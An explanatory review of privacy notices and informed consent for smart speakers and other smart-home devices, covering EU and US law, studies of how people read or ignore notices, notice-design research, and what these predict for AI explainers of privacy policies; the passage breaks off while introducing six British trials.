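# AI-Mediated Privacy Notices for Smart-Home Devices: What Research on Informed Consent Predicts

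## How people are asked to consent to smart-home data collection

Smart-home devices are household products, such as speakers, cameras, televisions and thermostats, that connect to the internet and send data about the home to the companies that run them. These companies describe their data practices (what they collect, keep, share and infer) in privacy notices. These notices range from a full privacy policy, the legal text that covers every practice, to a coloured light on the device or a ten-second spoken warning. Whoever sets up the device accepts the terms, usually by tapping a button in a phone app.

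That tap is informed consent only if the person agreed freely and understood what they were agreeing to. Few people read the policy. AI systems can now summarise a policy and answer questions about it in ordinary language. A system that does this is an AI explainer, and a notice that reaches people through it is an AI-mediated notice. Whether people would understand more with this help is an open question. Smart speakers are a good test case because many models have no screen to show a notice on.

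### A smart speaker from the box to daily use

In the European Union, the seller must give the first notice before the sale, telling the buyer what data the smart speaker can generate. The buyer is not always the user. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 users of Amazon and Google speakers at home, three of whom had received the speaker as a gift.

The user next installs a phone app and creates an account. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the privacy regulators of the EU's member states, examines this stage in detail in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Every voice assistant then on the market needed at least one registered user. The board wanted that person to be informed in the app store, before downloading the app. In practice, the user often sees the privacy policy of an account that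 also covers email, shopping or video. The board described a hypothetical company that makes people accept a 30-page policy covering email, cloud storage and social media before they can use its assistant, and concluded that the company would be breaking the EU's transparency rules.

One person in a household accepts the terms for data collection. In the study by Lau and colleagues, 15 of the 17 users had set up their smart speakers themselves, and the other two had left it to their spouses. Eleven of the 15 lived with other people who used the speaker but had not accepted any terms.

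Once the speaker is running, its microphones are always on. It holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer and checks them, on the device, for a wake word such as "Alexa". No audio leaves the home until it detects a match. The software can't be certain of a match, so it computes a confidence score and starts transmitting when the score passes a threshold. With a high threshold the speaker often fails to respond to its owner, and with a low one it transmits speech that wasn't addressed to it. Developers tend to set a low threshold on the device and run a stricter check on their servers, according to the EDPB, so some unwanted audio has already left the home by the time the second check rejects it.

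The company's servers turn the recording into text, extract the request and its details, and find an answer or carry out the command. If an outside developer's app handles the request, the developer usually receives the request and its details but not the recording. Those details can still be sensitive, for instance when the app deals with health.

Amazon's FAQ page *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes how its Echo speakers record audio. The audio Amazon receives includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word. A ring of light turns blue while the device is recording, which is a just-in-time notice, one that people see or hear at the moment of collection. Echo devices can also play a tone, but on many models the user has to switch it on, whereas the EDPB had recommended both a visible and an audible signal because people talk to a speaker without looking at it. Customers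 who join Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, also get Follow Up Mode, which is on by default and lets them make further requests without repeating the wake word.

The blue light shows that audio is leaving the home, but not what happens to it afterward. To find that out, a person has to go to the app's privacy menu or the web page. There they would learn that they can have recordings and transcripts deleted after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings at all. Even if they choose not to save recordings, Amazon keeps the text transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation. The company trains its models on customers' interactions, has people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them, and may keep using a system trained on data that the customer has since deleted.

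Owners therefore accept the terms before they have spoken to the device, and the most specific information is in menus they have to look for. The users Lau and colleagues interviewed rarely used privacy controls such as the mute button and the log of past recordings.

### Notice and choice, and the law now

Consent to smart-home data collection rests on the legal idea of notice and choice, under which a company may use personal data if it tells people what it does and lets them accept or decline. The best-known American statement of this idea is *Fair Information Practice Principles*, a chapter of the report on online privacy that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent to Congress in 1998. The Commission reviewed 25 years of government reports and codes from the United States, Canada and Europe, including an influential 1973 report by the US Department of Health,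 Education, and Welfare. It found five common principles: notice, choice, access to one's own data, the accuracy and security of that data, and enforcement.

The Commission called notice "the most fundamental" principle. People cannot decide whether to hand over data without knowing what a company will do with it, and the Commission thought that choice, access and enforcement meant little without that knowledge. A proper notice would identify who collects the data, what they collect and how, how they will use it, who else may receive it, whether the person can refuse and what happens if they do, and how the company protects the data. Choice applied to secondary uses, which go beyond what the transaction needs. An opt-in rule forbids these uses unless the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows them unless the person objects.

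The Commission had websites in mind. It wrote that a company could easily give notice by posting a disclosure and that a visitor could choose by clicking a box, although it also wanted the disclosure to be "unavoidable and understandable". A smart speaker has no page for a disclosure or box to click. The principles also weren't binding by themselves, since the Commission accepted that a code without enforcement is "merely suggestive". By 2000 it had concluded that Congress needed to legislate.

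In the EU the duties are binding. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a company that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it, and must keep the request for consent clearly apart from other matters in a written declaration. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide for organisations, sets out four conditions, and consent fails if any one of them is missing:

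- Freely given: the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A company may not make its core service depend on consent to data uses that the service does not need.
- Specific: the company asks separately for each purpose, and "improving user experience" is too vague to count as one.
- Informed: before agreeing, the person receives the company's identity, the purpose, the type of data and the right to withdraw.
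- Unambiguous: the person does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not qualify.

Article 12 of the regulation requires companies to give customers information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". It does not require companies to check whether any particular customer has understood.

Much of what a smart speaker does does not legally require consent. The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications, requires prior consent for storing or reading information on someone's device, except where this is strictly necessary to deliver a service the person has asked for. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applied that exception to carrying out spoken requests, which can rest on the contract between the company and the registered user. The contract does not generally cover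 training the company's models. Advertising profiles always need consent, and recognising people by their voices needs explicit consent. An accidental activation is very unlikely to count as consent. The board also warned against confusing agreement to a contract with consent under the GDPR, which is easy to do when setup has a single "accept" button.

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) adds a second layer of requirements for connected products. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and requires that customers be informed before they sign a contract (Carette, *The EU Data Act now applies*). Anyone who sells, rents or leases a connected product must provide the information "in a clear and comprehensible manner" (Article 3, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*). The list of required information begins with the type, format and estimated volume of data the product can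 generate. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed so that users can access their data easily and by default.

A buyer who knows only the format and volume of the data can learn little about what a company might infer from it. That remains a matter for the GDPR notice, because the Data Act leaves the GDPR's information duties unchanged, according to a recital reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX. Under the same recital, users should also be told about later changes, including a change in the company's purpose for using the data.

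The European rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and on 21 October 2026 the member states announced their negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would drop the consent requirement where storing or reading data on a device is necessary to provide a service, measure audiences or keep the device secure, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. These exceptions could affect speakers and televisions in the home, which the ePrivacy Directive also covers, although the debate has centred on cookie banners. The member states also want to simplify the GDPR's information duties in some "low risk" situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). As of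 late October, the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, and its talks with the Council could not start until it did.

### Four steps from notice to consent

A notice produces informed consent only if a person encounters it, understands it, judges how the data practices it describes would affect them, and is able to choose. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

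Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days. An owner who never opens the privacy menu will not see this. One who does may think "transcripts" means recordings, or may understand the term but not know whether a month of transcribed requests could reveal anything important. Even an owner who understands all this may find the alternatives poor, because Amazon warns that its voice ID feature, which recognises who is speaking, stops working for customers who choose not to save recordings.

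Even people who know the technology can be aware that a device collects data and still misjudge the consequences. Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues interviewed eleven owners from eight American households for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018). Seven of the households included someone with a background in computer science or the technology industry. The owners generally trusted well-known manufacturers to protect them and did not check whether they did. They doubted that devices without a camera or microphone, such as light bulbs and thermostats, posed a privacy risk, and were unaware that software could use data from these devices to infer when they slept or when the house was empty. Many of the speaker users whom Lau and colleagues interviewed reasoned that recording everything would take too much storage to be worthwhile for a company. Both groups were small and keen on new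 gadgets, so it is unclear from the interviews how common these beliefs are.

The losses at each step compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all buyers open a notice, 60% of those understand it, half of those can judge the consequences, and 80% of those have an acceptable way to refuse. Then 12% of buyers have given informed consent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). A study that measured only understanding, among people who opened the notice, would report 60%.

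Studies usually measure only one step of consent. An experiment that gives people a notice and then a quiz tests what they understood, but it ensures that they see the notice and doesn't measure how they judge the terms or what they choose. Counting clicks on a policy link shows who opened the policy, but not what they learned from it. An AI explainer could raise quiz scores considerably without changing how many people consult it or what happens to those who refuse.

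### How researchers test comprehension

Tested comprehension is the share of questions about data practices that people answer correctly. It depends heavily on how the researcher designs the test.

Participants in a recall test read the privacy notice and then answer questions from memory, while those in an open-book test can consult the notice as they answer. The recall test better matches the situation of someone using a smart speaker months after setting it up, and the open-book test suits a shopper checking a detail before buying. An AI explainer complicates the open-book test because participants can ask it the test questions and copy its answers. Their scores then reflect the quality of those answers at least as much as their own understanding.

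The questions also vary. Factual questions test whether people know something the notice states, such as how long Amazon keeps transcripts if you have chosen not to save recordings. Interpretive questions test whether people can apply that information. Suppose you have chosen not to save recordings, and on Monday you ask the speaker about a rash. Could the company still have your question in writing on Friday? It could, because it may keep a transcript, but someone who remembers only that the recording is deleted after processing may well say no. Interpretive questions come closer to testing the understanding that consent requires, and a study that uses only easy factual questions will make any notice seem better understood than it is.

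Studies of privacy notices also differ in whether participants have to look at the notice. Forced-exposure studies, in which the researcher tells participants to read or use the notice, measure what it can do for people who pay attention. Natural-exposure studies let participants ignore the notice, as they can at home, so they measure its effect on people in general, most of whom may never open it. Multiplying a forced-exposure score by the share of people who would have looked is not a reliable way to estimate that general effect, because people who choose to look are probably more interested than the average participant and may learn more.

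Scores also need a correction for guessing. Let p be the share of answers that are correct and g the share expected by chance, which is one half for true/false items and one quarter when there are four options. If people know a fraction k of the answers and guess the rest blindly, then p = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 75% on true/false items becomes (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so participants knew about half of the answers. The same score on four-option items becomes 67%. Raw percentages from studies with different question formats are therefore not comparable without this correction. The correction also widens differences between groups. If a group that saw no notice scores 60% on the true/false items and the group that saw one scores 75%, the raw gain is 15 points and the corrected gain is 30.

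The formula assumes that people who do not know an answer pick at random, but often they do not. Some can rule out an option or two, which makes the corrected score too high. Others confidently believe something false, such as that deleting a recording deletes everything connected with it. A group with such beliefs can score below chance, which makes the corrected score negative. A "don't know" option reduces guessing and therefore the need for the correction. Individual scores on short quizzes are still noisy. On ten true/false items, a person who knows nothing and guesses at random will get seven or more right about 17% of the time.

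### Who runs the explainer

An AI explainer may belong to the device maker or to a third party. The maker's version could be a smart speaker that answers spoken questions about what data it keeps. Because the maker can connect the explainer to the customer's account and the company's records, it could in principle report what the company has stored from the customer's kitchen in the past week, but the maker also earns money when people accept data collection.

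A third-party explainer might be a tool from a consumer group or a general chatbot that someone gives the privacy policy to. Its operator isn't trying to sell the speaker. However, it can only use what the maker has published, and policies leave gaps. The person's questions also go to another company with its own data practices.

European law also treats the two kinds of explainer differently. The company that decides how the data will be used must inform people, and the EDPB urged makers of voice assistants to build spoken interfaces for this purpose, with concise information that people can hear again. Because people must receive the information before they consent, a maker's explainer that provides it only when asked can add to the notice but cannot replace it. Even an accurate summary from an unconnected chatbot does not fulfil the maker's duty. With either explainer, the person still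 makes the decision, whereas a privacy assistant is software that recommends privacy choices or makes them on someone's behalf.

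## The case that notices cannot inform most people

Some legal scholars believe that notice and choice has failed for reasons that better writing cannot fix. Fred Cate argued in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* (2006) that regulators had reduced a broad set of limits on data use to a duty to post a notice and offer a choice, which companies could meet with texts that nobody read. Daniel Solove, in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), called the result "privacy self-management". The law leaves people to weigh the risks and benefits of handing over data, company by company, and accepts almost any use of the data once they agree. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), made the same charge against disclosure laws in general, including those covering mortgages, investments and medical treatment. All four wanted the law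 to rely less on consent.

Their combined argument runs as follows:

1. Reading a notice costs a person more than it is likely to return, so ignoring it is reasonable.
2. People who do read it find wording so vague that even experts disagree about what it allows.
3. Clear wording would still not reveal the harm, which often comes later, when someone combines the data with data from elsewhere.
4. Data practices are complicated, so a short notice leaves out risks and a full one is too long to read. No format can fix that.

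An AI explainer could conceivably make a policy quick to consult and easy to follow, but it could not tell users what other companies will do with the data in five years.

### The cost of reading

The best-known figure in this debate is 244 hours a year. In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long an American internet user would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular sites. A typical policy had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute. For the number of sites they started from monthly audience figures, 112 sites at home and 59 at work. They multiplied by twelve and then took off 26% and 34% respectively, because people return to the same sites. That left 1,462 sites a year:

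1,462 policies × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 244 hours.

They also converted the time into money, using economists' estimates that value leisure at about a quarter of the average wage ($4.48 an hour at the time) and working time at twice the wage ($35.86). At those rates, the reading would cost each person $3,534 a year and the country's 221 million internet users a total of $781 billion. By comparison, all online advertising in the United States brought in about $21 billion in 2007.

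The number of sites is the weakest input to the estimate of 244 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor based their discount for repeat visits on a comparison of weekly and monthly figures, but the discount over a whole year should probably be larger. Not everyone needs to read every word, either. Participants in their study took about six minutes to find a single fact in a policy, which would still add up to 154 hours a year. But the sceptics' argument doesn't depend on a precise figure, because even half of 244 hours would mean twenty minutes of privacy policies every day. Some sceptics have nevertheless overstated the reading time. Ben-Shahar (2017), in his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency*, put it at 76 full-time days, whereas 244 hours is about 30 eight-hour working days.

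The University of Michigan's *How to create better privacy policies* (2017) points out that the estimate predates both phones with dozens of apps and the smart home. The reading time for home devices alone looks manageable. At McDonald and Cranor's pace, someone with ten connected devices could read all ten policies in under two hours, and a hallway camera's policy may be more worth ten minutes than a recipe site's. The sceptics would reply that people would have to read those ten policies on top of every other disclosure. Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of the book in which Ben-Shahar and Schneider expanded their case, retells a day they imagined for a person who reads every disclosure. This person pauses the television to read the fine print in a commercial and then studies the warning label on the toaster at breakfast.

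Most people skip or skim notices, as the cost estimate would suggest. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. A "quick join" button let students skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that needed about half an hour. Students could not skip the terms of service, but they spent only 51 seconds on a text that needed about a quarter of an hour. The researchers had planted a clause in those terms that passed users' data to the National Security Agency and to employers, and another that took the user's first-born child as payment. Most participants accepted the terms (93%) and missed the clauses (98%).

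"Missed" may be slightly too strong. UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site, describes the 98% as people who agreed without raising any concerns, and a student could have noticed the clause about the child and taken it for a joke. The reading times are stronger evidence that students didn't read the terms carefully.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group more likely to tell pollsters that they read policies. Of these, 77.6% skipped the policy and 91.4% accepted it. One of its planted clauses let NameDrop switch on the camera or microphone of the user's device at any time without further warning, which would worry the owner of a smart speaker.

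These were survey participants with nothing at stake, and the older group had been told they could delete the account afterward. Real customers read even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, cited by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

### Vague wording and data combined later

Reading a privacy notice would help less if readers cannot agree on what it means. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015), Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues asked privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers standing in for ordinary internet users to answer nine basic questions about the same policies from shopping, news and entertainment companies. The questions covered what data each company collected, how it used them and how long it kept them. The groups largely agreed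 about some kinds of collection and deletion. They disagreed most about sharing, and the experts sometimes disagreed with one another. Reidenberg and colleagues concluded that policies might be misleading the public badly enough to count as legally deceptive, and that notice and choice fails where a reasonable person cannot understand the notice.

Clearer wording may not be enough either. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* reports that Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz had 1,441 Americans read excerpts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's scanning of email. Some saw older wording that had been judged too vague to inform anyone, and others saw newer, explicit wording. The participants appear to have read closely, yet the wording made no measurable difference to their views. Many found the practices highly intrusive but believed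 they had agreed to them, even after reading the vague version. Strahilevitz's explanation was that lawyers look at the language, whereas other people rely on their experience of what companies do. If so, people would bring the same preconceptions to an accurate paraphrase from an AI system.

Solove's problem of aggregation is that pieces of data that reveal little separately can cause harm later, when someone combines them. A family might reasonably let one company store its thermostat readings and another keep its spoken shopping lists, since neither reveals much. Someone who later obtains both could work out when the house is empty, who lives there and perhaps that one of the residents is pregnant. Neither company could have warned the family during setup, because neither knew what the other would hold or who would eventually buy the data. The owners whom Zheng and colleagues interviewed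 did not realise that thermostat data alone could reveal when they slept.

Solove's argument is hard to test by experiment because a comprehension quiz needs correct answers, and nobody knows them when the person consents. An AI explainer could at least describe the kinds of inference that heating data make possible, which few policies do. How likely those inferences are for this family, and how much they would harm it, would still be a guess.

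### Simpler notices

The usual response is to write shorter and plainer notices. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) tested that response with people who had good reason to pay attention. They ran a sham online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to support research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Before the questions, respondents saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions differed in how fully they followed recommended practices such as clear headings, concrete examples and readable type.

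The policy was deliberately bad, and its clearest version told people that the researchers would sell their answers, give them to insurance companies and not keep them secure. The design of the notice had little or no effect on what respondents understood, how much they disclosed or what they expected to happen to their data. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said, and so were those who had seen the blank screen. Because Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that disclosures are useless, the two sent their prediction to colleagues before collecting data. Ben-Shahar later told Congress that a warning box modelled on food labels, which closely resembles a privacy label, had done no better.

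If a clear notice of an alarming policy leaves people no better informed than a blank screen, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone read it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that simpler text does not attract attention, but weak evidence about whether people who read it attentively would understand it.

Pearman, Young and Cranor (2022), in *User-friendly yet rarely read*, separated the two. A large American health insurer was building a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their coverage. The chatbot would send personal health data to Google Cloud, where HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would not apply, so the insurer needed each customer's authorization. The insurer's own version was a PDF that opened in a separate tab. After watching six people struggle with it, the researchers rewrote it in plainer words and added a summary page at the front. After watching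 six more people, they merged everything into one page, with a shaded box at the top that ended "Data stored by Google Cloud is not subject to HIPAA."

They then asked 761 people to imagine having a painful ankle and wanting to ask the chatbot what their insurance would cover. Each person went through one of the three versions on the way to the chatbot and answered questions about it. Nobody had told them to read anything, so this was close to natural exposure. To test forced exposure, the researchers then sent them back to read the authorization carefully and repeated many of the questions.

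| Share of the 761 participants who... | On the way to the chatbot | After careful rereading |
|---|---|---|
| knew that Google Cloud would receive their data | 39.2% | 79.1% |
| knew that HIPAA would not always cover the data | 20.9% | 59.1% |
| wrongly thought Google Cloud staff could look at the data without further permission | 21.3% | 53.9% |
| would use the chatbot | 63.1% | 43.6% |

On the first reading, the redesign did not significantly improve what people understood. Most missed that Google Cloud was involved, even with the shaded box. After careful reading, however, 73.1% and 65.3% of those with the two rewritten versions answered the HIPAA question correctly, compared with 38.8% of those with the insurer's original. Careful reading also produced new errors. More than half of the participants believed that Google Cloud's employees could look at the data without permission, although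 the authorization said they could not.

Some people did not think a document with "HIPAA" in its title needed reading. In the interviews, several took the term as a promise that nobody would share their data. Pearman and colleagues therefore ran a second survey of 456 people, in which half saw "federal healthcare privacy laws" instead of the acronym, but the new wording made no difference. Of these participants, 65.6% believed that HIPAA stops any person or company from sharing health data without the patient's permission, which it does not. Pearman and colleagues suggested that researchers try other approaches, such as quizzes and conversation, because following the recommended practices had helped so little.

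*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on designs that force people to slow down. In it, 293 parents saw the privacy policy of a learning website for young children in one of six formats, then took a six-question quiz from memory. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The share who got at least five answers right varied more, from 14.5% with a version that spread the policy over six pages and added explanatory notes to 41.7% with an added slideshow that held each slide on the screen for at least five seconds. With plain text, it was 17.4%. The slideshow's gain over plain text is uncertain, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the slideshow reliably beat only one other format. Parents given plain text spent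 a median of ten seconds on it, compared with 70 seconds for those given the slideshow, most of whom still got fewer than five answers right.

### What this predicts for AI explainers

The sceptics made their case before chatbots could explain a privacy policy. Their argument still implies that most people will not open an AI explainer, and that those who do will make the same choices they would have made without it.

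On the first prediction, an explainer does reduce the time and effort needed. A two-minute conversation for each of McDonald and Cranor's 1,462 sites would take 49 hours a year instead of 244. But an experiment by Svirsky (2025) suggests that time and effort are not the only obstacles to people informing themselves. Participants chose between a 50-cent bonus and no bonus, knowing that one of the two options meant giving out their Facebook profile. They could find out which immediately and for free by clicking a button. 56% did not click, and only 40% kept their profile private. Yet when the terms were shown upfront, people were willing to give up nearly an hour's wages to protect it. Not knowing apparently made it easier to take the money. Someone who has just unpacked a new speaker and wants to hear music may have a similar reason not to ask about privacy.

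The Me2B Alliance's *Consumer Perception of Legal Policies in Digital Technology* (2022) reports on interviews with consumers about tools that rate or explain legal policies. None of the interviewees had heard of such tools, and half said that a score would not change what they did. The interviews predate today's chatbots, so consumers may now be more aware of these tools, but the indifference to scores might persist.

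Where the company puts the explainer will matter too. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied cookie banners in a field experiment and found that hiding options behind extra clicks made people much more likely to choose the ones that were easier to reach. An explainer behind a link in a settings menu would probably get as little use as the menu does. One that started automatically during setup might do better, but studies of links to written policies can't show by how much.

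The evidence on the second prediction is split. In three of the groups that Ma and colleagues studied, parents could consent regardless of their quiz score. Of those who failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, compared with 96.9% (31 of 32) of those who passed. This is what the sceptics would expect if understanding made no difference. In the study by Pearman and colleagues, however, willingness to use the chatbot fell by almost 20 percentage points after people read the authorization properly. Nearly half of those who became less willing gave privacy reasons, such as the lack of HIPAA protection or discomfort with Google storing health data.

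That fall may have come partly from the instruction to reread, which can suggest to people that something is wrong, and partly from the mistaken belief about Google's employees. The answers were also hypothetical. Still, the difference between the two studies makes sense, because parents roughly expect a children's learning site to collect some data, while it is an unpleasant surprise to learn that health records will lose the protection of health law. Understanding a notice seems more likely to change a person's decision when it describes something they did not expect and would not have wanted. Smart speakers have such practices, such as keeping transcripts of requests even when the customer chose not to save the recordings.

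### Calo's reply

Ryan Calo argues in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012) that sceptics generalised from the failure of one kind of notice, the long text written by lawyers. Calo adds that regulators had hardly tried the alternatives, such as building the warning into the experience of using a product, as when a phone's camera makes a shutter sound. Waldman (2018) likewise blames policies that are confusing, inconspicuous and inscrutable, and Bubb's review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider concludes that the best design for disclosure is still undecided. Some evidence supports them. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, tested 24 ways of presenting online terms on nearly 8,000 consumers and found that short bullet-point summaries with icons improved comprehension by up to 36%.

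Calo's reply works well against the reading-cost estimate, the NameDrop studies and the work on vague wording, which all concern ordinary policies. It works less well against Ben-Shahar and Chilton or Pearman and colleagues, who tested notices that followed the best advice available and found that people in a hurry ignored those too. But both teams tested a page of text that people had to get past before doing what they wanted, so their results are little evidence of how people treat a notice that comes when they already have a question. Better design also does not answer Solove's point about aggregation, because a shutter sound signals only that someone has taken a picture, and the harm may depend on where the picture goes next.

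## The case that well-designed notices do inform people

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from researchers who draw a different conclusion from it. Lorrie Faith Cranor, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote both the estimate of 244 hours of reading a year and the study of the health insurer's chatbot. She has spent much of the past twenty years designing better notices with colleagues such as Florian Schaub, Patrick Gage Kelley and Pardis Emami-Naeini. In their view, privacy policies fail for reasons that designers can change. The policies are too long, appear when people are busy with something else, sit behind a link or on another device, and are laid out differently by each company.

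The designers do not think that good design is enough. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, Cranor (2012) argued that standard notices also need companies to adopt them and regulators to enforce them. For example, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard finished in 2002, let websites publish their data practices in a form that browsers could read, but too few sites adopted it for browsers to make much use of it.

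If well-designed notices do inform people, an AI explainer has to improve on those notices, which is harder than improving on an ordinary privacy policy.

### The choices open to a designer

Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices*, sorted the decisions behind any notice into four:

- Timing: a notice can come at setup, just before the device collects data, when the situation changes (a guest arrives, say), at regular intervals, continuously, or when someone asks for it.
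- Channel: it can come from the device itself, from something else the person uses, such as a phone or an email account, or from a public source, such as a sign on the door.
- Modality: people can see it, hear it or feel it as a vibration, or software can read it for them.
- Control: a blocking notice stops people until they respond, while a non-blocking one offers a choice without interrupting them. The choice can also be somewhere else entirely, for instance in a settings menu.

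Privacy notices can vary in timing, channel, modality and control, which gives 216 combinations (6 × 3 × 4 × 3), though many would be useless. A typical smart speaker's privacy policy appears as text on a phone during setup, and the user must press "accept" to continue. It reaches only the person holding the phone. In contrast, the blue light on an Amazon Echo turns on at the moment of recording, and everyone in the room can see it.

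Schaub and colleagues recommended spreading the information over several short notices, each given when it is relevant. A smart speaker might give a few words at setup about the data practices people least expect, a spoken sentence the first time someone asks it about their health, and the full policy in the app for anyone who wants it. An AI explainer that waits for questions is an on-demand notice, so it depends on people thinking to ask. An explainer that gave information at relevant moments without being asked would be closer to what Schaub and colleagues recommended.

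### Privacy labels

The designers' best-known proposal is the privacy label, which is short and uses the same layout and terms for every company. According to lecture slides from the University of Chicago, the shared layout lets people learn where to find an answer and compare companies, and people have to learn the shared terms only once.

Standard wording achieved little without the table. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* (2009), McDonald, Cranor and two colleagues tested the policies of six companies on 749 internet users. Participants saw either a company's original policy, a "layered" notice with a short standard summary in front of the full text, or a bulleted report in standard phrases. They answered questions faster with the standard formats but less accurately with the layered notices, and no format let them understand the policies reliably.

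*A "Nutrition Label" for Privacy* (Kelley, Bresee and colleagues, 2009) reports a laboratory study in which 24 people found information faster and more accurately in a tabular privacy notice than in ordinary policies. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley and colleagues, 2010) reports an online experiment with 789 people that compared five formats: a full table, a shorter table, a short text in the same standard terms, an ordinary policy and a layered policy. The two tables and the short text improved accuracy, speed and enjoyment of the task.

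Participants in both experiments had to look things up. The results show that a label is a good reference for people who consult it, as a careful shopper might, but they do not show how many people would consult one.

A designer can also cut too much from a notice. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Gluck, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) reports three online studies of short privacy notices for fitness trackers. The researchers removed practices that most people already expected, such as counting steps, so that readers could pay more attention to the rest. The short notices did inform people, but removing the expected practices sometimes made people less aware of them without making them more aware of the practices that remained. Wording the notice to stress benefits or risks made no difference. An AI explainer that leaves out practices it takes to be obvious may therefore reduce people's understanding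 of those practices without improving their understanding of the others.

In *Putting Privacy Notices to the Test*, Cranor gives examples of notices that don't seem to work and others that improved over several rounds of design and testing. On this account, researchers have to find a good layout by experiment, and a designer's confidence is weak evidence that a notice works.

### A notice that people were free to ignore

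Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, gave short notices a harder test. They asked 2,274 members of a German survey panel for feedback on a new fitness app and let them click through a demonstration. The app was fictitious. Its privacy notice described four data practices in fewer than 60 words. Some participants saw a mild version, in which the app kept location data encrypted on the phone. Others saw an intrusive version, in which the app stored the data unencrypted in the cloud and shared it with advertisers.

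The notice appeared behind a link, on its own screen, or in pieces at the bottom of the screens that described the relevant features. Participants did not know that the study was about privacy. Afterward they answered eight multiple-choice questions, with five options each, about the app's data practices from memory. Another group saw no notice and had to guess.

The scores work out as follows:

| Where the notice appeared | Correct answers, mild practices | Correct answers, intrusive practices |
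|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (guessing) | 35% | 17% |
| In pieces, next to each feature | 46% | 33% |
| On a screen of its own | 58% | 50% |

Blind guessing would have produced 20%. Without a notice, then, people tended to assume that the app treated their data well, and when it did not, they were wrong more often than if they had guessed. People given only a link were hardly better informed than those with no notice, because just 16 of 652 (2.5%) clicked it.

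People skimmed the notices placed next to each feature, spending two or three seconds on text that takes about twelve to read. When the notice had a screen of its own, they spent eight to eleven seconds on it. Ebert and colleagues had expected the notices next to each feature to do best, since they appeared where they were most relevant. The results support the designers' general claim. But some interruption seems to help, which counts against one of their favourite ideas, that a notice should fit smoothly into what the person is already doing.

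People also reacted to what they read. Those who saw the intrusive notice on its own screen rated their intention to use the app about one point lower, on a six-point scale, than people who saw no notice. The notice lowered intention by 0.6 points when it was shown in pieces and had no effect when it was placed behind a link.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton, and Pearman and colleagues, found nothing like this with notices that people could skim. The most likely reason is length. Sixty words about four practices are easier to take in at a glance than even a well-laid-out privacy policy or health-data authorization. Ebert and colleagues cite another experiment that fits this explanation, in which people signing up to a fictitious social network could choose whether to read its policy. Those offered about 300 words learned more, in less time, than those offered about 2,000.

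Unlike ordinary users, the participants had been asked for their opinion of the app, which gave them a reason to look. They were also at a computer and gave the app no real data. People at home who want to play music would probably read less. Many smart speakers also have no screen, and a 55-word notice read aloud at 150 words a minute would take 22 seconds.

### Six British trials

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six randomised trials, including the failures. The British government commissioned the trials, and 7,953 people across the UK took part between May and July 2018. Each person used two mock websites, knowing that a quiz would follow, and earned about 10p for each correct answer. Every trial compared an ordinary page with three redesigns, and every quiz had eight multiple-choice questions.

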